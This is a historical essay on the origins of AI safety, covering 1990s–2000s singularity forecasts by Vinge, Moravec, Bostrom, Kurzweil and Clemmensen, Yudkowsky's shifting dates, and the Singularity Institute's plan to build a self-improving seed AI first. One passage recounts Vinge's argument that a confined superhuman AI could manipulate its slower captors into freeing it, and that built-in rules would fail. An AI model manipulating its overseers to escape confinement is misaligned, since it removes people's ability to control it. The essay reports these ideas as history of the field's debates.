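# Early singularity dates and the plan to build AI first: what histories of AI safety leave out

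## The usual account of how AI safety began, and the people and ideas in it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially how to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. In the best-known account of how the field began, a few people saw around 2000 that machines smarter than humans could be dangerous, but most scientists ignored them for years. Then AI became powerful, and companies, politicians and the press began to listen.

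Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who attended neither high school nor college, is the central figure in most versions. In a 2023 TED talk, he said he had worked since 2001 on "aligning" powerful AI, which means shaping its preferences and behaviour so that it does not kill everyone. He also said he had "more or less founded the field" when nobody else thought the work rewarding enough (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). In a profile, TIME (2023) credited him with more than two decades of warnings. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote in a 2025 profile, which also ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, that Yudkowsky had been Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher for the last 20 years.

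Good sources support the usual account's claim that worries about AI were first ignored and later heard. In a blog post about Yudkowsky's 2025 book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues considered such worries "comically premature". The book became a bestseller, and a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress in January 2026, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reported. By that September, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, were also giving warnings, according to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

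Some recent versions present this history as a story of vindication. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) contrasted critics who dismissed AI as a bubble, and got nearly everything wrong, with a small group who said seemingly insane things for ten years and were right. One of Bregman's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would be browsing the web on their own and hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots. That forecast is impressive, but a record that starts about ten years ago leaves out any singularity date given in 1993 or 1999, whether it would count for the group or against it.

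Much of the usual account is true, but it may leave out what the early figures expected to happen, when, and who they thought would do it. Several of them predicted when superhuman AI would arrive. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, had a build-first aim, meaning that it intended to create the first superhuman AI itself, before a rival technology or a careless developer determined the outcome. Its plans assumed hand-coded AI, whose abilities programmers design and write, whereas today's leading systems learn their abilities by training on data.

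Whether later accounts omit these things still needs checking. The TIME profile gives the institute's founding year and later name, but not what the founders meant to build. However, the profile is only a few paragraphs long, and Yudkowsky had only six minutes on stage. Short pieces leave out most things, so an omission from one is weak evidence. Longer accounts can differ. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology, opens its overview with the years 1998 to 2002 and "publications related to creating a superhuman AI".

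### Singularity, seed AI and the other terms

The singularity is the point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. This sense of the word comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. He used it in a magazine article in 1983 and explained it at length in 1993 for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the step from humans to their successors to be as large as the step from animals to humans. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, while animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works.

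Vinge considered several routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to their computers that together they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He thought linking people and machines, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, but the Singularity Institute chose to pursue AI.

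Other people have used "singularity" to mean different things. Vinge credited an early use to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had talked in the 1950s of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster, and not superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books did much to spread the term, defined it in 2001 as technological change so rapid and profound that it would be a rupture in human history. A date for Kurzweil's singularity is therefore not necessarily a date for the first superhuman AI, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing old predictions.

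Many of these writers expected an intelligence explosion to produce the singularity. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quoted. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that is more or less the subject of AI safety.

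Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the process would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, it could be very slow or stop. Vinge thought it would be fast, perhaps the blink of an eye, because each generation of minds would do the next round of design work more quickly. He also doubted that the machine would be docile. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

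Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can. Before that label became standard, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* of a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind", where "transhuman" means beyond the human level.

A seed AI starts out below the human level. Its designers give it the ability to understand and rewrite its own program, so that each version can produce a somewhat better one, until it passes the human level and continues to improve. The Singularity Institute defined it as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" in a 2001 announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit. Good began with a machine already better than people at everything, which somebody would first have to build. A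 seed AI needs to be good at only one thing, improving itself, and can in theory acquire the rest. This makes it easier to see how a very small group could regard superhuman AI as a project it could take on itself.

Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are benevolent towards humans and stay that way. Keeping them benevolent is the hard part, because a seed AI rewrites itself and later versions could lose the goals of the first. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated this as a design problem, and set out to describe the features and "cognitive architecture" that a benevolent AI would require. Friendly AI therefore began as part of a plan for building an AI, which people who know it only as an early term for AI safety can miss.

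### The mailing lists and the institute

Many of the people in this history met by email. The Extropians were technological optimists who hoped that science would give people better minds and much longer lives, perhaps without limit. Their organisation, the Extropy Institute, ran a mailing list in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among the notable members. The Extropy Institute closed about six years after the Singularity Institute was founded. In May 2006 its president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), told members in *ANNOUNCE* that the board believed it had "served its mission".

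Yudkowsky was young even by the standards of that list. Born in September 1979, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at 17. In the spring of 1999 he started his own list for Singularitarians, people who want the singularity to happen and work to bring it about. The launch notice, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), named the Extropians list as the new list's "original parent" and promised to pool members' "time, brains, influence, and money". The list was for people with projects, and the notice invited requests for investment as well as advice.

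SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000. Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about a future technology when it lies too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and SL4 was for those who could discuss the most shocking ideas calmly. Newcomers got little help. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a notice from early 2002, Yudkowsky warned that the list usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". He also thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server, so the split from the Extropians was evidently friendly.

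A member of both lists later wrote a memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. It describes the main question on SL4 as whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would be dangerous. It also says he was set on building Friendly AI from about the start of the list, so at least this participant remembered the plan to build it. The memoir is a weaker source on the timing of the argument about danger. The writer was looking back more than twenty years and admits that parts of the story are hazy, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to sometime between 2000 and 2003.

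The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence grew out of the same small circle. Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel met on the Extropians list, which she had joined at the end of 1998. She moved from Germany to the United States in July 2000 and had his surname by September, when she introduced herself to the list in *Introducing another Atkins* (Atkins, 2000) after almost two years of mostly silent reading. The couple and Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, and the Atkinses supplied the money. That autumn, Brian Atkins signed his messages as the institute's director and Yudkowsky, then just turning 21, as its research fellow. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in 2005 and took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

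The TED talk and TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, both date Yudkowsky's work from 2001. That is a fair date for the work on an AI's goals, since *Creating Friendly AI* appeared that year. But a history that starts in 2001 misses the institute's founding and more than four years of his writing about the singularity.

### Other roots of the field

People worried about thinking machines long before the institute existed, including some who built them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, wrote the chatbot Eliza in the mid-1960s and was disturbed by its effect on users. He found that such programs could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Uenuma (2026) recounts the warnings that followed in *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Weizenbaum worried about what people would do and believe around quite simple machines,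 not about a singularity.

People were also arguing about how to control superhuman AI well before 2000. Drexler had proposed that people could confine such machines, physically or by rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied in his paper that if you were locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely find "helpful advice" to give them that would happen to set you free. He thought rules built into the machine's mind were no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He also expected laws against superhuman AI to fail, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else built it first. That left people the freedom to "establish initial conditions". Vinge did not conclude that anyone should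 found an institute and build superhuman AI, but someone who accepted his argument could easily arrive at the build-first aim.

The remark that nobody else found the problem rewarding enough to work on should be read narrowly. Others had seen the danger and argued about it in print, but working on it full-time seems to have been rare in 2001. The field later gained other institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from 2005 to 2024. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were influential, but a mistaken forecast by any of them does not show that everyone who worried about AI shared it.

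### Reading old dates

Old documents contain both forecasts, which are judgements of when something will probably happen, and target dates, by which a project's members plan to finish. Suppose a surveyor writes in 2000 that someone will probably have bridged a river by 2020, while a builder plans to finish a bridge there in 2008. If there is no bridge in 2009, the builder has missed a target, perhaps only for lack of money, but the surveyor may still be right. Someone who plans to build a superhuman AI can give both kinds of date, so it takes some care to tell them apart.

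Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was, or how firmly somebody predicted it. A reader who has watched AI become powerful may therefore remember a warning from 2000 as a forecast of the present, and forget the predicted date and proposed design that came with it.

The remedy is to go back to what people wrote at the time and see what they expected, and by when. We can then check which later accounts still mention those expectations, and whether the field's foresight looks any different with the missing parts included. The dates come first because they are the easiest to check.

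## 1993 to 2002: the dates predicted for the singularity

Vinge's 1993 paper contains two deadlines. He wrote in the abstract that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. He presented the paper at the end of March 1993, so that deadline was March 2023. In the body of the paper, he gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which allows about seven more years.

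The range is the more careful of the two. Vinge added it because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and the date in a forecast of "thirty years from now" moves later each time someone repeats it. I. J. Good's well-known forecast was already close to failing. He had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which in 1993 had less than eight years left. Vinge gave no probability for his own range. He wrote only that a date outside it would surprise him, which might mean odds of four to one or of fifty to one.

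Vinge relied largely on the trend in hardware. Computers had improved along what he called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended on that continuing. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as a brain. Because writing the software would involve false starts and experiments, he thought the first self-aware machines would probably need hardware a good deal more powerful than a brain. His forecast therefore started from the date when hardware would match the brain and added time to work out the software, for which he had no comparable trend.

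Even the first part was uncertain, because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. Vinge described a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 15 years, and a factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or about 50 years. The estimates at the workshop thus ranged from 2002 to about 2042. If the last group was right, Vinge thought,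 the singularity might never come, because chips would become too complex to design and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

In 1998, replying to critics, Vinge described how software could fail to keep pace with hardware. He imagined a rule called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would improve software by the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware power would produce only linear growth in what people could do with it. He did not claim that the rule was true, but that September he ranked a future in which people never learn to manage complex software as the second most likely outcome, behind a very fast singularity arising from networks of small devices.

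He nevertheless kept the dates. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) recalled the 2005 to 2030 range and said that friends now asked him whether the singularity was on schedule. He answered that he still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, "with the time schedule shown above". His evidence was again about hardware. Computers had reached petaflops speeds (a million billion calculations a second) and seemed to be on track with Moravec's projections. He did not repeat the thirty-year deadline, so 2030 is the fairer date to hold him to.

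### Moravec, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Clemmensen

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain. He worked out how fast a computer would have to run to do the retina's job and scaled the result up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he arrived at about ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. These dates are for hardware powerful enough for humanlike intelligence, which would also require software that had yet to be written.

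In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled using the term "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, where Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the name. Moravec argued that people who took part in the transition would find it smooth and understandable, and he intended to "ride that curve".

Nick Bostrom used a similar method in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), but allowed a wider range for the brain, from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. If Moore's law held, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom concluded that there was a good case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Vinge had left open how long the software would take. In a comment on Vinge's idea the same year, Bostrom guessed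 that with adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms might succeed in as little as a few years, though he added that nobody could be sure. He was forecasting only superintelligence, and thought it unfortunate that some people had defined the singularity to include an unknowable future.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020. By 2029, he expected people to mostly accept machines' claims to be conscious. His best-known date, 2045, comes from a later book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and refers to a much higher level of total machine intelligence, so 2029 is the better date to compare with Vinge's forecast. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he described the singularity as an amplification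 of human intelligence "through our merger with the non-biological form we're creating".

The agreement among these four is weaker evidence than it looks. Vinge relied on Moravec for the hardware trend, and Bostrom took the lower end of his range from Moravec's work. All four assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper at about the same rate and that software would follow reasonably soon after the hardware, so they would all be wrong if the software took fifty years.

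Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who designed data communications equipment, predicted an earlier date using a different argument. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, expected the singularity to begin with an entity "modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human", by which he meant more technically creative. This entity would be a team of one or more people and a computer system. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, retrieved and calculated. A screen, a joystick and a microphone would probably be enough hardware, and only the software was missing. Once the team could improve its own software, it would take over the computers on the internet within hours and gain control of useful companies within weeks at most.

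On this view, the singularity requires neither a computer as powerful as a brain nor a theory of how thinking works, which helps explain why Clemmensen's date was so early. The copy of the 1996 paper that another list member saved gives no year for the singularity. But in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, Clemmensen (2001) told the Extropians list that he had predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come no later than 2006, and that he still thought so. He also recalled telling someone that people should disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance.

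Six months later, in *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Clemmensen (2002) admitted that the prediction was "arbitrary" and the year 2006 a guess, though "not completely ridiculous". He was encouraged that everyone he knew of who had changed their date had moved it earlier, closer to his. Those changes would support his date only if people had made them because of something they had learned about the world, not in response to each other.

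### The sceptics in Robin Hanson's discussion

Conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so in 1998 Hanson tried to keep one to a single topic, Vinge's version of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Good, Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler were among those who were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each comment, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

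Most of the critics accepted that superhuman minds were coming. Vinge remarked that people usually disputed that a machine could match a human at all, whereas this group mostly disputed his claim that humans could not understand what came afterwards. They also doubted that change would be so fast.

In his own comment, Hanson pointed out that an engineer that keeps making itself one per cent smarter can reach infinite intelligence in a finite time if the job stays equally hard, but that the job may get harder once the easy improvements are used up. For example, better computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the chips had become harder to design. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message sent during the list discussion, Hanson (1998) took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He replied that human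 progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of much faster computing had barely changed the rate.

Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, had no doubt that human-level AI would eventually arrive, but he questioned whether it would quickly lead to much greater intelligence. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet made anything smarter than themselves. He thought large gains beyond the human level might take years, decades or even centuries, and that the rest of the economy would slow their effects. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If More was right, Vinge could still have been correct about when the first superhuman mind would appear, but that date would matter much less.

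Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, came closest to attacking the dates themselves. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He applied the same scepticism to hardware. If people could model a small insect's intelligence now, a computer a million times more powerful in forty years would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need new design methods, and trends in processor speed can't predict when someone will invent them.

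Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. As a result, the best-organised critical discussion of the singularity in the 1990s hardly tested Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030.

### Yudkowsky's dates

Yudkowsky began with a late date. In November 1996 he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians list (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). In the version that Hanson quoted two years later, computers reach human equivalence around 2035 if hardware keeps improving at its old rate, and then take over the work of improving computers. Their first doubling of speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing power becomes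 infinite around 2039. When Hanson criticised this argument, Yudkowsky said it was only an illustration of feedback and that a real singularity would probably not follow such a neat schedule.

By October 1997 he had moved the most probable date to 2008. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, explained that between 1980 and 1995 the "E.T.S.", presumably the estimated time of the singularity, had fallen from 2035 to 2020. That is a fall of fifteen years in fifteen years, or one year per year. If E is the expected date and t is the year in which someone makes the estimate, then

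E = 2035 − (t − 1980).

The singularity arrives when the expected date, E, equals the current year, t. Then 2t = 4015, so t is 2007.5, which Yudkowsky rounded to 2008. The wait fell from 55 years in 1980 to 25 years in 1995, a drop of two years every year, so it would reach zero twelve and a half years later.

The extrapolation is weak. A straight line passes through any two points, so two points can't show a trend. Yudkowsky also didn't say whose estimates they were, and small changes in them affect the result a good deal. If the 1995 estimate had been 2025 instead of 2020, the lines would meet in 2013, and if it had been 2030, they would meet in 2021. More seriously, the line tracks people's opinions about AI, which can change for reasons unrelated to progress. Someone with good grounds to think the estimate would keep falling to 2008 could use those grounds directly, without the line.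 Yudkowsky was not entirely serious about the method. He called it "my oddest calculating method yet" and said he found it strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounded "so meta".

Other remarks in the same message sound more sincere. He thought the singularity could come any day and that, for all anyone knew at the time, it could have come when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb. He expected it by 2025 at the latest, and once big money started going into the work, he would give two-to-one odds that the singularity or the death of the world would follow within two years. The year 2008 was thus the middle of a wide range of possible dates, and it depended partly on funding.

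The next predicted dates were later. Yudkowsky wrote in *Major Technologies* (January 1999) that "it should all be over by" 2025, with 2005 as the minimum and 2040 as the maximum. "It" included human extinction as well as the singularity, since he feared that nanotechnology would destroy the world first. So 2025 was his estimate for when one or the other would have happened, not for superhuman AI alone.

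In September 1999, a list member asked Yudkowsky about his figure of 2020, which was labelled "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, answered that this was how long AI researchers would take to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. The fifteen years between these dates are his estimate, at the age of 19, of the difference he might make himself. In October he posted a "hoped-for timeline", *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), in which a Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would start a seed AI on 8 January 2008 and reach a planetwide singularity by two o'clock that afternoon.

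### The four reasons for 2008

By January 2001 the institute existed, and Yudkowsky had settled on 2008 again. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) noted the change from a list of opinions Yudkowsky had revised, where the singularity had "moved from 2025 to 2008". Fehlinger was pleased. He remembered an even earlier prediction of 2035, when he would be 83, and now it seemed the singularity would come before he had retired or paid off his mortgage. He asked what the new date was based on.

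In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) warned a correspondent not to count on the singularity getting him out of his mortgage, since the range of predicted dates still went up to 2020. But 2025 now seemed to Yudkowsky "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", and he gave four reasons for the change in his estimate.

First, he had stopped imagining that the whole human race would pool its computers to build a seed AI at the end of a long development. He had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers linked to work as one. Fehlinger would have had to take this on trust. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked where the design and the plans for development, funding and staff were written up. Yudkowsky (2001) quoted the message in his reply the next day. The questions were reasonable, because other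 people could not easily assess his private belief that he had solved the problem.

His second reason was that much of the brain's computing power might only compensate for its slow neurons. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2001 ran through around a billion steps a second. Some tasks are naturally serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. A processor can work through the steps in order, but a brain that needs an answer within half a second has time for only about a hundred, so it has to do more in each step by using huge numbers of neurons in parallel. Yudkowsky compared this to a spreadsheet, which needs very little parallel power on a fast chip but would need a massive amount on a 200 Hz chip. If much of the brain's power is compensation of this kind, anyone who counts neurons to estimate how much hardware an AI needs will get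 far too high a figure. Yudkowsky cut his own estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Cutting the required computing power by a factor of 1,000 removes about ten doublings, and cutting it by a factor of 10,000 removes about thirteen. At eighteen months per doubling, the required computer arrives 15 to 20 years sooner. Yudkowsky's date had moved by 17 years, so this argument alone could account for the change.

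The argument is sensible but incomplete. Neurons are slow, and a machine built from faster parts need not copy the brain's way of working. But Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the size of the cut, and none can be derived from the spreadsheet. Some of what the brain does, such as processing a whole visual scene at once, is naturally parallel, and fast chips don't reduce the hardware needed for that by a comparable amount. How much hardware an AI needs therefore depends on how much of the brain's work is naturally parallel, which nobody had measured. Even a correct figure would only bring forward the date when the hardware was ready. Yudkowsky could treat that as nearly the date of the singularity because he believed, for his first reason, that he knew how to write the software.

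The third reason was that several fields had moved faster than he expected. He named nanotechnology above all and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of singularity ideas. Of the four reasons, only this one refers to events other people could have checked, but he gave no examples.

The fourth reason was that Yudkowsky had changed the question he was asking. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect a Social Security pension, and now he asked when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. The first question depends on how late the singularity could possibly be, and the second on how early, so the same person with the same beliefs might answer 2025 to the first and 2008 to the second. At least part of the change may therefore have come from reporting a different point in the same range, and a reader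 who sees only that the date moved from 2025 to 2008 will overestimate how much he had learned in between.

### Forecasts or target dates?

Yudkowsky often denied that he was predicting anything. In his comment for Hanson's discussion in 1998, he mentioned his "Singularity 2005" T-shirts and explained that the date was a target, not a prediction. In June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* that a futurist "sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". On the first day of 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced in *SITE* a long strategy document with a target date of 2010. In that document, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and that finishing by 2005 would be preferable. His most explicit statement is undated but mentions the Singularity Institute. In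 it he wrote that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur, but had a target date. He would have liked it to happen in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving that with a hundred million dollars a year, while the institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

His messages from late 2001 and early 2002 are hard to reconcile with this. In October 2001, list members were discussing whether young people expect the singularity sooner, and one joked that forecasters who choose a date such as 2040 or 2050 will have retired or died before they can look foolish. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, replied that fear of embarrassment leads people to plan for 2040 "when 2005-2020 covers nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". Without an organised drive for the singularity, he would extend the range to 2025. He considered 2050 absurd unless there was a nuclear war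 or a worldwide revolt against machines. He added that he was saying this publicly and accepted that he might be wrong.

Three months later, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) asked for an update in *When Singularity?*. He had searched the archive and thought that Yudkowsky's range in January 2001 had been 2008 to 2025. The range had actually ended at 2020, and Yudkowsky had just given up the 2025 date. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, answered that the range was currently 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015", and did not object that he only had a target rather than a forecast.

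The table sorts the dates by what Yudkowsky said about them at the time.

| Message | Date | What he said it was for | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2008, and by 2025 at the latest | The singularity | Forecast |
| January 1999 | 2025, with a range of 2005 to 2040 | The singularity or human extinction | Forecast |
| September 1999 | 2020 | AI, if other people run the work | Forecast |
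| September 1999 | 2005 | AI, as he would like it | Wish |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | The singularity, in a "hoped-for timeline" | Wish |
| January 2000 | 2010, with 2005 preferable | Completion of his plan | Target date |
| January 2001 | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | The "expected Singularity" | Forecast |
| October 2001 | 2005 to 2020, or to 2025 without an organised drive | Nine-tenths of the probability | Forecast |
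| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | The singularity | Forecast |

Yudkowsky's denial that he was making predictions is fair for 2005 and 2010. He called those dates wishes or targets from the start, so quoting "Singularity 2005" as a failed prediction misreads him. But his range of "2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015" was a forecast, because it rated some years as more likely than others, and a target has no probability attached. He had been making forecasts alongside the targets all along. In the same comment in which he explained the T-shirts, he said that Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was exactly his own guess. Some years later he said that 2008 to 2015 had been his "real guess", and that he had got the wider range by moving the ends outwards until earlier or later dates no longer seemed very likely.

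The institute hoped to finish building its AI in 2008, and Yudkowsky expected the singularity that year, in part because he expected to cause it. His confidence in the plan therefore made him more confident in the date, and it is hard to say afterwards whether the plan or the forecast failed.

The institute never had a hundred million dollars a year, which is a good excuse for missing the 2005 date. The lack of money doesn't excuse the forecast of October 2001, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for the possibility that nobody would organise a serious effort, which added only five years.

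## 1999 to 2001: the plan to build the first superhuman AI

Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the target date in "The Plan to Singularity" because he thought it was the probable deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies into play", not because he thought it was the most likely year for superhuman AI. He mainly meant molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's proposal for machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could also build copies of themselves. Such machines could make enormous numbers of weapons, and one that copied itself without limit might consume everything around it, an accident people called grey goo. Yudkowsky considered "nanowar", the large-scale military use of the technology, far more likely and far deadlier than grey goo.

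The race against nanotechnology was a fairly new idea. *Nanotechnology*, a November 1996 mailing-list post apparently by Yudkowsky, predicted the singularity in about 2025, well before nanotechnology became as familiar as it is in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. If superhuman minds were going to come first anyway, nobody had to hurry. By January 1999 Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would come first, which gave him a reason to build an AI soon.

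### The argument for building an AI first

Yudkowsky made his argument in pieces across a very long document. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Nanotechnology will soon be able to destroy humanity.
2. Caution, laws and deterrence will not prevent its misuse.
3. Only a superhuman mind could prevent it.
4. With enough effort, people can build a superhuman AI before anyone develops nanotechnology.
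5. The AI will use its power well.

Therefore people should build a seed AI first, by 2010 if they can.

He argued for the first four premises and largely took the fifth for granted.

Yudkowsky based his dates for nanotechnology on other people's estimates and on news from laboratories. The researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes a passage on this from "Staring into the Singularity" in his 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. In the passage, Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which reached atomic scale in about 2035. But the graph predated the scanning tunnelling microscope, which researchers had since used to spell "IBM" in xenon atoms. He believed Drexler's ballpark figure was now 2013, and his own guess, in 1999, was "no later than 2010".

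In the Plan, Yudkowsky estimated when nanotechnology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no singularity intervened. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance by 2012. He then moved the 2012 date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. Elsewhere in the document, he feared that the deadline might be closer to 2005.

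His main reason for such early dates was that much of the equipment already existed. Laboratories could produce any DNA sequence, turn it into a protein and place single atoms where they liked. He wrote in the essay that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein to build a device that would give people nanotechnology overnight. That may be true, but the hard part is finding the right protein, and we can't estimate how long that will take from the fact that the equipment exists. Forecasts of AI based on computer hardware had the same problem.

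Yudkowsky thought the misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain. He expected powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, try to keep it from everyone else, and use it at once for blackmail or attack. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. One of the papers that convinced him was Mark Gubrud's "Nanotechnology and International Security", in the archives of the Foresight Institute. Gubrud argued that rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to start a full-scale military build-up first, and that as the build-up continued, whoever struck first would gain an advantage. Yudkowsky saw AI as the remedy, but Gubrud treated it as part of the danger, since his scenario included military production "fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence".

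Yudkowsky had been blunter on the Extropians list in January 1999, writing that mutually assured destruction would not work, that threatened nuclear powers might strike first, and "so the world will blow up". He was answering a list member who had written that a nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people but would at worst set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, and that the singularity would still come. Yudkowsky found this reassuring, but he doubted that people would do any better the second time, because he guessed that the ability to make nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet.

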